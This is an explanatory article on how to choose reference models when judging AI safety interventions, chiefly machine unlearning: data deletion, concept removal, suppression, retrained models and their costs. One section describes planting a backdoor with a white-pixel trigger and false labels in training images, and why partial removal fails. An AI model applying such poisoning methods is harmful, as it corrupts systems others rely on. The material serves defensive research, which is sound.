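# Choosing the reference model when judging AI safety interventions

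## What a reference model is and which ones are in use

An AI safety intervention is a change developers make to a model to reduce the harm it can do, such as training a chatbot to decline certain requests or trying to remove its knowledge of how to grow pathogens. To find out whether the change worked, an evaluator has to compare the changed model with another model, called the reference model. There is usually more than one candidate, and whether the changed model passes can depend on which one the evaluator chooses.

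*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a drawing of a hypothetical case. A model has learned to recognise shapes from a dataset with many circles and only a few stars. Someone then asks for two particular circles and one star to be removed. The altered model gets the star wrong but still gets both circles right. It passes if the reference is a model trained on everything except those three shapes, because that model would also recognise the two circles, having learned about circles from all the others. It fails if the reference is a model that never saw any circles or stars.

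Data deletion removes only the influence of listed training examples, while concept removal takes out everything the model learned from all examples of a topic, listed or not. A developer who only has to honour an author's request to withdraw three virology papers needs data deletion, and the model can still know virology. A developer who wants the model to be useless to a bioterrorist needs concept removal. If the listed examples had no effect beyond what the model learned from other data, perfect data deletion leaves the model unchanged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore argues that when a model's internals have barely changed, this may be correct deletion or failed removal, and evaluators have to look at the model's behaviour to interpret it.

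### A comparison with a model nobody has

The effect of an intervention is the difference between the model a developer has and a reference model, which is the model that would exist if some particular thing had gone differently. If the question is what would have happened without the intervention, the reference model is the model as it stood just before, and the developer has normally saved a copy. Most other questions, such as what would have happened if certain papers had never been in the training data, require a model that nobody has trained, so someone has to build it or find a stand-in.

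Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that researchers often treat retraining from scratch as the gold standard, but that it is impractical for many language models because it takes a great deal of computation and access to the entire training set. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds also produce slightly different models, so even a faithful retraining yields only one of the models the recipe could have produced.

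### Terms for training and for removal

A language model's knowledge and habits are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text over a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had no instruction or safety training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant. Refusal training teaches that assistant to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a boundary, with the model either complying in full or declining outright depending on what the user seems to intend. During training, developers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints or snapshots.

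Unlearning research starts with a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds what it should keep. In privacy work, the two sets together make up the training data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that in work on dangerous capabilities, the sets are curated samples that need not have appeared in training. If the model never saw the forget documents, researchers cannot take them out of the training data and retrain.

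*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a removal method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), along with test questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. RMU fine-tunes a model to change its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), it pushes the activations on forget data toward random vectors while keeping those on retain data close to their values in the model before treatment.

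Removing material from a model after pretraining may achieve only suppression, in which the model stops producing the material regardless of what remains in its weights. To check for this, evaluators can run a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model on the removed material and see how fast the ability returns. Developers can instead use data filtering, which leaves the unwanted material out of pretraining.

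### The references in use

Evaluators mostly choose among six kinds of model and one kind of number.

| Reference | Question for the comparison | What else differs from the treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (the model just before the intervention) | What did the intervention change? | Nothing outside the intervention, though that may bundle new data, extra training and a new style of answer |
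| Retrained model (same recipe, from scratch, without the data in question) | Does the treated model behave as if the data had never been there? | Random seed; the amount or mix of the remaining data |
| Base model | What did all the training after pretraining do? | Instruction-following, chat format, tone |
| Earlier checkpoint | What has training added since that point? | Everything else the model learned in the interval |
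| Helpful-only model (follows instructions, has no training to refuse) | Is a low score inability or refusal? | Often the stage of training |
| Matched control (same amount and form of training, minus one ingredient) | Did this ingredient cause the change, or would any similar training have done so? | Whatever the experimenters failed to match |
| Fixed score, such as chance | Can the model still do the task in the test? | There is no second model, so the score alone cannot identify a cause |

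The original model is the natural reference for measuring side effects. If a removal method is supposed to leave arithmetic alone, evaluators can compare arithmetic performance before and after treatment. *The WMDP Benchmark* checks general knowledge and conversational fluency this way. But the original model doesn't show how a model should behave after successful removal. Successful removal and indiscriminate damage would both produce a large gap between the original and treated models.

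The retrained model does give unlearning a target, which is why *Unlearning Comparator* (2025) describes it as a gold standard. But it can't follow exactly the "same recipe", because once part of the text is removed, the new model must train on either less text or different text. Lee and colleagues tried each option once. In a language experiment, they trained one small model on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean, and its Korean-free counterpart on only the billion of English, which halved the training. In an arithmetic experiment, they replaced the multiplication and division with more English text, which kept the number of training steps the same but changed the mix.

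In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on text from which they had filtered out dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and dangerous applications. To match the unfiltered model's 550 billion training tokens, they trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. The repetition is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of keeping training length equal. For some abilities, though, filtering won't work. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which may arise from so many different training examples that there is no natural subset to leave out.

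A base model is a flawed reference for judging refusal training because it lacks other training as well. It may answer a harmful question badly because it does not reliably answer questions. Released chat models are flawed references for a different reason. Their makers have not disclosed the safety data or the training pipeline, so a difference in refusals is hard to trace to any cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of models that turn down harmless requests, encounters this problem, so its main experiments start from base models and add training of known content. This is a sound use of a base model, since it serves as the common starting point for the models being compared rather than as one of them.

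An earlier checkpoint from the same run has fewer other differences from the final model. If developers added the material in question late, in a single fine-tuning stage, the checkpoint from just before that stage is close to a model that was never trained on it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept such a checkpoint as a substitute when retraining is infeasible, provided that researchers state what it does and does not approximate. No such checkpoint exists for material scattered through pretraining. A company's previous release is also not an earlier checkpoint of its current one. Yuan and colleagues compare two OpenAI products, o3 and GPT-5, and warn that they differ in architecture, training data and overall capability.

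Helpful-only models exist because refusals distort capability tests. A model that declines a virology question gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanied their release, Anthropic reports using a helpful-only version for several biology tests where refusals would have lowered the scores. This version came from an earlier snapshot than the released model and still declined or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that some flaws in scientific reasoning may be more pronounced in it, but judges that the refusals did not significantly affect its conclusions about what the model can do. A conclusion about the effect of refusal training, drawn by subtracting one version's score from the other's, would be weaker because the difference would also include the effect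 of whatever the model learned between the two snapshots.

A matched control addresses the possibility that any further training would have had the same effect. Yuan and colleagues built a matched pair to test "safe-completions", a kind of safety training that rewards answers for being both safe and useful, whereas refusal training teaches a model to answer some requests and refuse others. The two models shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus, an amount of safety training and the rest of the recipe, and only the kind of safety training was meant to differ. This is a much cleaner comparison than o3 against GPT-5, but because both models had safety training, it can't show what either kind does compared with none.

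The reference can also be a fixed score. The questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* have four options each, so blind guessing earns 25 percent, and a treated model that scores close to this appears to have lost the knowledge. Anyone can apply this standard without training another model. But a model that the treatment has broken will also score about 25 percent, and a model that never read about weapons might score higher by using its general knowledge of biology. Low scores on written answers have the same weakness. Yoon and colleagues observe that a blanket refusal can push the overlap with a forbidden answer toward zero, whereas a retrained model may still give partly correct answers.

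The choice of reference model can reverse whether a behaviour counts as good. *BLADE* (2026) presents a removal method that sometimes makes the model emit non-linguistic tokens when it meets a forget-set question, and counts this as a feature because a plausible wrong answer could mislead someone. This is a reasonable preference for a product that handles hazardous material, but a model does not behave this way merely because some documents were missing from its training. Yoon and colleagues expect such a model to sometimes produce plausible but incorrect answers, so by that standard the gibberish is a discrepancy.

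### Other meanings of "reference model"

The vocabulary of this field is unsettled, and "reference model" is among the least consistent terms. Lee and colleagues use it for the model before unlearning, and use "oracle" for a model trained on the same pretraining data with everything directly related to the unwanted capability filtered out. Yoon and colleagues use "reference model" for the retrained model, or the best available substitute for it, and recommend judging success by closeness to that model. If the reference model were instead the one Lee and colleagues describe, a model that had undergone no unlearning would get a perfect score.

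*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses both senses of "reference model" in one passage. The retrained model is the natural choice of reference, but it is unavailable, so the method uses the original model as a proxy and queries it only on held-out inputs.

"Reference model" has another meaning in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and the training objective discourages the new model from drifting too far from it. Descriptions of RMU use the term similarly. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes RMU as preserving activations on retain data relative to a "frozen reference model". In this sense, a reference model is part of the training procedure. An evaluator may later use the same file as the original model to compare with the result, but that is a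 separate use.

Other labels also vary between papers. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the retrained model the "oracle", while *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "retain-only model". In the latter title, "reference-specific" refers to metrics that depend on fixed reference answers or classifiers. *The WMDP Benchmark* uses "base" for a chat model that has not yet had RMU. In all these papers, the description of what the comparison model was trained on is a better guide than its name.

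"Unlearning" has two incompatible definitions, both from 2026. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for data deletion, while Triantafillou and colleagues call data deletion "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for concept removal. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone which reference model an unlearning result needs.

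## State the claim, then derive the reference from it

A developer who says that a model has "unlearned" something could mean several things, so an evaluator should write out the full claim before choosing a reference. "The model behaves as if these 100 documents had never been in its training data" is a claim of data deletion. "The model behaves as if it had never read anything on this topic" is a claim of concept removal. "The model does not produce this material when people ask for it" is a claim of suppression.

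Data deletion and concept removal need a reference with a different training history. Suppression concerns only the model's outputs, so an evaluator can judge it by comparing them with a fixed limit, such as the score from guessing, and with the original model's outputs.

The reason for the intervention usually shows which claim the developer needs to make. If someone objects that a company trained on their personal data without consent, the company needs data deletion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that it may not matter then if the model can still infer things about the person from other data the company had permission to use. The paper also describes a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that required Google to hide certain search results about a person in the relevant countries, but not necessarily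 to erase the information from its storage. Because the ruling required suppression, a comparison with a retrained model would test something the court had not asked for.

### Formal definitions

Call the training data D, the forget set S and the training procedure A. The original model is then A(D), and the retrained model is A(D∖S), where D∖S means everything in D except S. A removal method takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and produces an altered model U. Repeated runs with different random seeds give a spread of retrained models and a spread of altered ones. Data deletion succeeds if the two spreads are close. In the standard definition, they are (ε,δ)-close if, for every set R of possible models,

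Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

R can be any property of a model, such as answering a particular question correctly. Suppose half of all retrained models answer it correctly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between about 45 and 55 percent of the altered models must also answer it correctly. A positive δ widens this range slightly. When both numbers are zero, the altered and retrained models have identical distributions and the deletion is exact. The form of the definition comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single training record can affect the resulting model.

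Almost nobody can verify this definition directly for a large model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, note that the only known exact methods for neural networks involve retraining either the whole model or the affected members of a group of models. For approximate methods, the values of ε and δ are generally unknown. Yoon and colleagues therefore accept other measures of distance, in weights or in behaviour, as long as the reference is a model retrained on D∖S.

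By this definition, an altered model that still answers questions about deleted documents passes if retrained models answer them too.

For concept removal, Triantafillou and colleagues replace S in the reference with S-full, the set of every example in D of the behaviour or concept. The removal method still receives only S, a representative sample of S-full, but its output should be indistinguishable from A(D∖S-full). They present this as a sketch and leave the measure of closeness open. If S already contains every example, concept removal and data deletion have the same reference. Otherwise, the method has to generalise from the examples in S to ones nobody has listed.

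A forget set that is only a sample doesn't determine what S-full contains. Three virology papers could represent coronaviruses, virology or the whole of biology. Bogen and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with Spider-Man. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of the character it can find, but pictures of people in Spider-Man costumes would remain. If it removed everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, it would lose a great deal that it wanted to keep. Retraining can't settle where the boundary should be, so the developer has to describe S-full in words, preferably before seeing any results.

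### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 80 percent on a multiple-choice test about a hazardous topic, where guessing earns 25 percent. Its training data included 1,000 documents on the topic, and the developer has a list of 100 of them. After the developer applies a removal method, the model scores 30 percent. The developer also retrains the model twice for comparison. Without the 100 listed documents it scores 76 percent, and without all 1,000 it scores 40 percent.

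A common measure of success is the share of the gap between the original model and the reference that the treatment closed. Here, that share is (80 − 30) / (80 − the reference score).

| Claim | Reference | Reference score | Share of gap closed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | Retrained without the 100 listed documents | 76% | 50/4 = 1,250% | Far too far |
| Concept removal | Retrained without all 1,000 documents | 40% | 50/40 = 125% | Somewhat too far |
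| Suppression to the level of guessing | Chance | 25% | 50/55 = 91% | Not quite far enough |

The treated model is the same in every row. If the developer promised only to delete the 100 documents, the model has lost 46 points it should have kept. If the developer promised to remove the topic, the model scores 10 points lower than one that never read about it, perhaps because the treatment damaged related knowledge or taught the model to avoid the subject. If the developer promised that the model would do no better than guessing, its score is still 5 points too high.

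A gentler treatment that left the model at 76 percent would close 100 percent of the gap for data deletion, 10 percent for concept removal and 7 percent for suppression to chance. Percentages like these are also unstable when the gap is small. If the model retrained without the 100 documents had scored 77 instead of 76 because of a different random seed, the 1,250 percent figure would have been 1,667 percent. Evaluators should report the scores themselves along with any ratio.

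### Why deleting a document may change almost nothing

In the example, removing 100 documents from training lowers the score by only 4 points because the other 900 teach much of the same material. Researchers measure such redundancy by comparing models trained with and without a given example. An example's self-influence, also called its memorisation score, is the probability that a model predicts it correctly after training on all the data, minus that probability when the example is left out. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score because a model will give that answer only if it has seen that photograph, while an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat has a score near zero. Cross-influence is how much training on one example changes the probability that a model predicts a different example correctly.

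According to Triantafillou and colleagues, these two quantities determine what data deletion should do. If the forget set has low self-influence and low cross-influence, the model should not change. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model should get worse on the forget set only. If both are high, it should also get worse on other examples. Concept removal with the same forget set could require a large change in all three cases, because its reference also excludes all other examples of the concept.

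Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of memorisation on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest memorisation scores, those with the highest, and those closest to the midpoint. They then scored each treated model by how closely its accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images matched that of a retrained model. The untreated original model matched the retrained model well when the forget set held the least memorised images, but very badly when it held the most memorised ones. Removal methods that teach the model new labels for the forget set did badly on the least memorised images because they pushed accuracy below that of the retrained model, which Zhao and colleagues call "overforgetting".

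They also tried a mixed forget set of 3,000 images, with 1,000 from each level of memorisation. The best result came from leaving the model alone for the least memorised group and using a different removal method for each of the other two groups. This scored 0.965, where 1 is a perfect match with retraining, compared with 0.849 for the best of the four methods they applied to the whole forget set at once. An evaluator who expected every deletion to lower accuracy on the forget set would have preferred a worse method.

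However, memorisation scores describe one example at a time, and a set of examples can matter even when no single member does. If the training data contain ten copies of a document, each copy may score near zero because the other nine remain, yet deleting all ten could change the model considerably. Similarly, a model trained with differential privacy needs no further work when one record is deleted, but the guarantee weakens as more are deleted, and the standard bound rises from ε for one record to kε for k records. A developer who plans to leave the model unchanged therefore needs evidence about the forget set as a whole.

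The distinction also affects which tests make sense. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular example was in its training data, which is relevant to data deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that it is the wrong test for concept removal. The attack could fail on every document in the forget set while the model retained knowledge of the topic from other documents.

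### When the developer has found only part of the bad data

Much early work on unlearning dealt with privacy requests, where the person asking for deletion specifies the data. But developers who discover that someone has tampered with their training data will probably find only some of the corrupted examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) showed that deletion methods could fail badly in this situation.

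Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in 1 percent of the training images for a classifier. Each of these 500 images had a small patch of white pixels in the corner and a false label, so the model learned to assign any image with the patch to the same class. They then gave several removal methods a forget set containing between 10 and 100 percent of the poisoned images. When the forget set contained less than 80 percent of them, retraining from scratch without it had no effect on the backdoor, because a hundred or so leftover poisoned images were enough to teach it again.

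One removal method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It removed the backdoor with only 10 percent of the poisoned images identified, but lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points. It failed completely on a different kind of corruption, in which Goel and colleagues had swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. They found evidence that the backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, while the confusion between classes was spread across many.

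For the backdoor, the suitable reference is a model trained without any of the 500 poisoned images. Goel and colleagues could build one because they had planted the poison, but a developer who has found only part of it cannot. A model retrained after removing only the identified images would have been a misleading reference. It still has the backdoor, so the successfully repaired model would differ from it and appear to have failed. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise says that a naively retrained model is not the gold standard in this setting.

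Some later methods don't need a list of the bad training examples. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) presents one that uses a small substitute set of corrupted examples to estimate how the corruption shifted the model's weights, and then subtracts that shift. A developer without the original training data can still use this method, but can't retrain the model. Evidence that such a method works has to come from experiments in which researchers add the corruption themselves and also train a clean model.

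### Whether "unlearning" should mean only data deletion

Yoon and colleagues propose reserving "unlearning" for data deletion and naming other interventions after what they do. Some make certain outputs less likely, replace one answer with another, or train the model to refuse. Others scramble internal activations, as RMU does, or put a filter around the model without changing its weights. Yoon and colleagues consider these interventions useful, but none guarantees a result that resembles a retrained model.

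Their concern is that benchmarks often treat a failure to answer as evidence of deletion. They examine four:

- TOFU, which uses questions about fictitious authors, compares the treated model with a retrained one. This fits their definition, but several later papers used the same questions without the retrained model and counted failure to reproduce the answers as success.
- MUSE, which scores unlearning on six criteria, includes a retrained model and uses it to judge privacy leakage. For memorised text and knowledge, though, it treats lower scores as better without a full comparison with that model.
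- RWKU tests the removal of real-world knowledge with many kinds of question and attack. It has no retrained model, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how well suppression holds up.
- WMDP's hazardous subjects don't correspond to any defined part of the training data, so they say it measures the suppression of a capability.

MUSE's mixed approach could give a method conflicting targets. The method should match the retrained model on privacy leakage, but it does better on memorised knowledge by scoring as low as possible, even if the retrained model could still answer some of the questions.

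The strongest case for their definition involves abilities that go beyond the deleted examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, without permission. The new model gets better at mathematics, and the developer later has to remove the data. If the developer teaches the model to refuse the questions in that dataset, the removal will look completely successful on a test built from those questions, but the model will still be better at mathematics because of the data.

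Yoon and colleagues would test the treated model on new mathematics problems and compare it with a model retrained without the unauthorised reasoning. If the retrained model is worse at mathematics than the original model, the treated one has to be worse too, even if the developer would rather keep the improvement. If the retrained model is as good as the original, the treated one should keep its ability. An evaluator also shouldn't rely on individual memorisation scores, because each worked solution might have almost no measurable influence by itself even though thousands together teach a skill.

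Triantafillou and colleagues agree with Yoon and colleagues about the reference for data deletion, but the two groups disagree about what else can have one. Triantafillou and colleagues treat the removal of dangerous knowledge as concept removal, with its own retrained model. Yoon and colleagues treat it as a matter of policy, because someone has to decide whether "forget bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. The two positions are closer in practice than they look, because once a developer has specified S-full, it can serve as the forget set in Yoon and colleagues' definition, and a retrained model becomes a meaningful reference. Before that, "the model has forgotten bomb-making" is too vague to test against any particular retrained model.

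### Whether the retrained model is the right target

One objection is that the retrained model may behave worse than the developer wants, inventing an answer where a well-designed product would say that it doesn't know. Yoon and colleagues reply that this is an expected result of removing information, and that deleting data was never meant to guarantee truthful answers. This reply is sound if the developer claims only to have deleted the data. A developer who wants the model to decline to answer can train it to do so, but should report that as a separate intervention, because the refusals move the model away from its reference.

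A retrained model may also still reproduce the deleted material. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens word for word. They pretrained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and tested them on the first 50 tokens of every training document. Given the first half of each passage, the 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete about 152,000 of them exactly. The researchers then removed those passages from the training data and pretrained the model again from scratch.

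When Liu and colleagues removed only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the passages. When they removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent. The passages the models could still complete were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers searched the original training data for a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. So a retrained model can reproduce much of the removed text or almost none of it, depending on how broadly the developer defines a copy.

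The same problem occurs with images. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something that resembles him because the data included personal photographs of the character, such as those people might take at Disney World. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they discuss retraining, since removing particular examples doesn't guarantee that a model can't infer or generate similar material.

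Yoon and colleagues answer that a model which has learned a fact from authorised data should be able to state it. This seems right for a request to delete particular data, but it does little for safety, because a dangerous recipe is equally dangerous whichever document it came from. A developer worried about the recipe should claim concept removal or suppression, and a model retrained without one copy of the recipe is the wrong reference for either.

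Retraining a frontier model is expensive, but Yoon and colleagues don't think this practical objection justifies changing the definition. Researchers without a retrained model or a reasonable substitute can instead make a claim that doesn't depend on retraining, such as that the model no longer discloses certain information. This is often more honest when a hazardous topic is scattered throughout the pretraining corpus.

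In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) raise a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. Developers train language models in stages, and the order of those stages affects how the models respond to removal. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied when the refusals came in the sequence, then applied the same removal methods to the refusals, using only the forget set.

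The results depended heavily on the training order. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the forget-set answers less likely. In one 8-billion-parameter model, one pass of gradient ascent through the forget set reduced the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the refusals had come first in training, but by only 2.9 if they had come last. In the larger models, the change in mathematics accuracy also varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

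Yu and colleagues also analyze the simpler case of linear regression. They prove that if two models train on the same datasets in opposite orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent, the difference between their predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one of them can stay close to a given retrained model. They conclude that a removal method that uses only the forget set and ignores training order can't reliably match retraining.

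This is a serious problem for those removal methods but a weaker argument against using a retrained model as the reference. The training procedure A includes the order of its stages, so two models with different histories should each have their own retrained counterpart. The experiments measured how far the treated models diverged from one another, not how far they were from retrained models. Some of the divergence could therefore be legitimate, although the exponential growth in the linear case would eventually move at least one model away from its own counterpart. A retrained reference should keep the original order of stages.

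### Abilities with no list of examples to remove

Some claims have no retrained reference, even with unlimited computing power. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition of concept removal to behaviours for which a well-defined part of the training data can serve as S-full. This restriction may exclude general abilities such as edge detection.

Some dangerous abilities can also be derived from harmless knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Even if a developer retrained the model without any document that names such a molecule, it might still be able to derive the formulas. Leaving out all high-school chemistry would make the model worse at a vast number of harmless tasks, and its poor performance would be little evidence of whether a more selective treatment had worked. Users can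 also put the missing information into their prompts, and a model with good general reasoning may be able to use it as though it had never been removed.

In these cases, a developer can still claim that a model fails a specified task under specified conditions, including when users supply relevant documents. An evaluator can test that claim against a fixed score, and compare the treated model with the original to measure how much the treatment worsened performance on other tasks. The developer can't support the stronger claim that the model behaves as if it had never acquired the ability, because nobody can say what training data such a model would have had.

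## Build the model retrained without the data, or a stand-in for it

When a claim calls for a model retrained with the same recipe but without the data, the evaluator still has to decide which text counts as the data, what replaces it, and which other details of the recipe to hold fixed.

### Decide what to remove

A deletion request lists documents, but the same text may appear elsewhere in the training data. The models that Liu and colleagues retrained could still complete many deleted passages because near-duplicates remained. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated that experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences word for word, although none of them appeared in its training data in exactly that form.

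A filter that looks for shorter overlaps catches more copies, but no cut-off is completely safe. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on fragments of a passage, each too short for the filter to catch, and the models learned to complete the whole passage. Someone has to construct these fragments deliberately, so they matter less for building a reference than ordinary copies do.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes a workable filter. Hubble is a public suite of paired language models. In each pair, the "standard" model trains on ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" model trains on the same text with known passages inserted, such as book extracts and invented biographies. The researchers had to remove any existing copies of those passages from the web text. For passages of 11 to 40 tokens, they searched for exact matches. For longer ones, they searched for overlapping pieces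 half as long as the passage, starting a new piece every quarter of the passage's length. This removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002 percent of the total, and a manual check found few false matches. Test questions were often so short that matching them would have deleted too many harmless documents, so the researchers instead dropped any question that already appeared in the web text. An evaluator with a fixed forget set can't drop items this way, and should report results on very short items separately.

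String matching also misses paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of the biographies, and the models could still supply the personal details. When prompted with only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model did this better after many paraphrases than after equally many exact copies. A retrained model that keeps the paraphrases may therefore supply the "deleted" facts as well as the original does. Such a model is an acceptable reference for a claim about one document, but not for a claim about the facts.

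When the unwanted material is only a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document, deleting the whole document also removes other knowledge from the retrained model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off between losing the unwanted ability and keeping the rest than removing whole documents. But its classifier picks out tokens related to the topic, which are not always the ones that teach the dangerous ability, so some harmless related knowledge is lost too. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of what the filter removed before counting knowledge that the reference lacks as a failure in a treated model.

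### Drop the removed data or replace it

The formula A(D∖S) doesn't specify whether the evaluator should replace the removed data with other text. If the training recipe is one pass through the data, removing some of it means fewer training steps, but if the recipe is a fixed 1,000 steps, other text has to replace the removed data.

Lee and colleagues trained a model without the Korean text in their language experiment. It was trained on as much English as the original but with only about half as many weight updates. If it had been worse at English, the reason could have been that the original learned something useful about language in general from Korean, or that the original benefited from the extra updates. The learning rate also fell during each run, and it fell sooner in the shorter run.

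In the arithmetic experiment, the original model trained on one part arithmetic to three parts English. Half of that arithmetic was multiplication and division, which English replaced in the retrained model's data. Addition and subtraction made up about an eighth of the data for both models, so comparing them on those skills is fair. But English rose from three-quarters of the data to seven-eighths, so the retrained model trained on about 17 percent more of it and would have an advantage on any test of English.

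An evaluator who replaces data should therefore choose filler on subjects the models won't be tested on. Repeating some of the remaining text, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they filtered out biology, avoids introducing a new subject. Repetition is safe only in small amounts. Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which performance fell significantly once repeated data exceeded 3 percent of the corpus.

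The choice between dropping the forget set and replacing it matters more when the set is a large share of the training data. Korean was half of the training data, far more than most deletion requests would cover. The text that Wei and colleagues inserted came to 79.9 million tokens, counting repeats, or 0.08 percent of their smaller corpus. At that scale, dropping and replacing give almost the same training run. When the share is large and the budget allows, the evaluator can train both versions and check whether the verdict holds against both.

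### Match the rest of the recipe

The retrained model needs the original's architecture, tokenizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule. The order of the data is harder to preserve, because removing one document shifts everything after it. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem when inserting text by splicing the new passage between two documents in a 2,048-token training sequence, then trimming the sequence back to its original length. Nearly all the other text reached the models trained with and without the passage at the same step. An evaluator can do the reverse by cutting the unwanted document out of its sequence and filling only that gap.

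The order of the training data affects what a model memorises. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts included during only part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. If an evaluator reshuffled the data before retraining, the new model could therefore differ from the original even in how well it memorised text that both were trained on.

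How much a model memorises also depends on the total amount of training text. Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger corpus memorised them less. A model whose retraining was stopped early to save money is therefore a poor guide to what the full run would have memorised.

The retrained model also has to go through any later training stages, such as instruction and refusal training, and the data for these stages needs checking. Developers sometimes train on answers generated by an earlier version of the model, and if that version was trained on the forget set, its answers could reintroduce the material.

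### Train it more than once

With only one retrained model, an evaluator can't tell how much results vary from run to run. Hubble's results on WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, show how misleading one pair of models can be. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the perturbed model scored 45 percent and the standard one 41 after training on 500 billion tokens, but 38 and 43 after training on 100 billion. It is hard to see why the inserted text would help in the longer run and hurt in the shorter one, and on the other accuracy tests the models in each pair scored within 2 points of each other. The WSC gaps are probably noise, but an evaluator with only one pair could easily have reported a side effect of 4 or 5 points.

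If scores vary between retrained models with a standard deviation of s, the average of k models has a standard error of s/√k. With a standard deviation of 2 points, four runs give an average accurate to about 1 point. A claim about one deployed model requires repeating only the retraining. A claim about a removal method also requires several original models, since the method might work better on some than on others.

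Wei and colleagues found a source of replication that takes less compute. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, aiming for more than 1,000 examples at each of the two lowest levels. They could then compare, within one model, texts it was trained on with similar texts it wasn't. This captures the variation between texts but not between training runs.

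### What retraining costs

Wei and colleagues needed 1,130 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train a 1-billion-parameter Hubble model on 100 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model took 7,620 GPU-hours, or about five days on 64 chips, so five runs of the smaller model use less compute than one run of the larger. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, and retraining the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model once on that many would take more than 1.1 million GPU-hours.

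One training run can serve several evaluations. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten experiments in a single run by altering 1.8 percent of its 210 billion training tokens. An evaluator could similarly leave out several unrelated forget sets at once and use the resulting model as the reference for each. This works only if the sets don't affect one another, so a set of chemistry papers and a set of chemistry questions should not be left out of the same run. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a way to check for such interactions beforehand by briefly continuing training from an existing checkpoint, and found them negligible among their ten experiments. Wei and colleagues ran a similar check by training three models, each with one category of inserted text. Each model matched the one trained with all three categories.

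### Stand-ins, ranked by their errors

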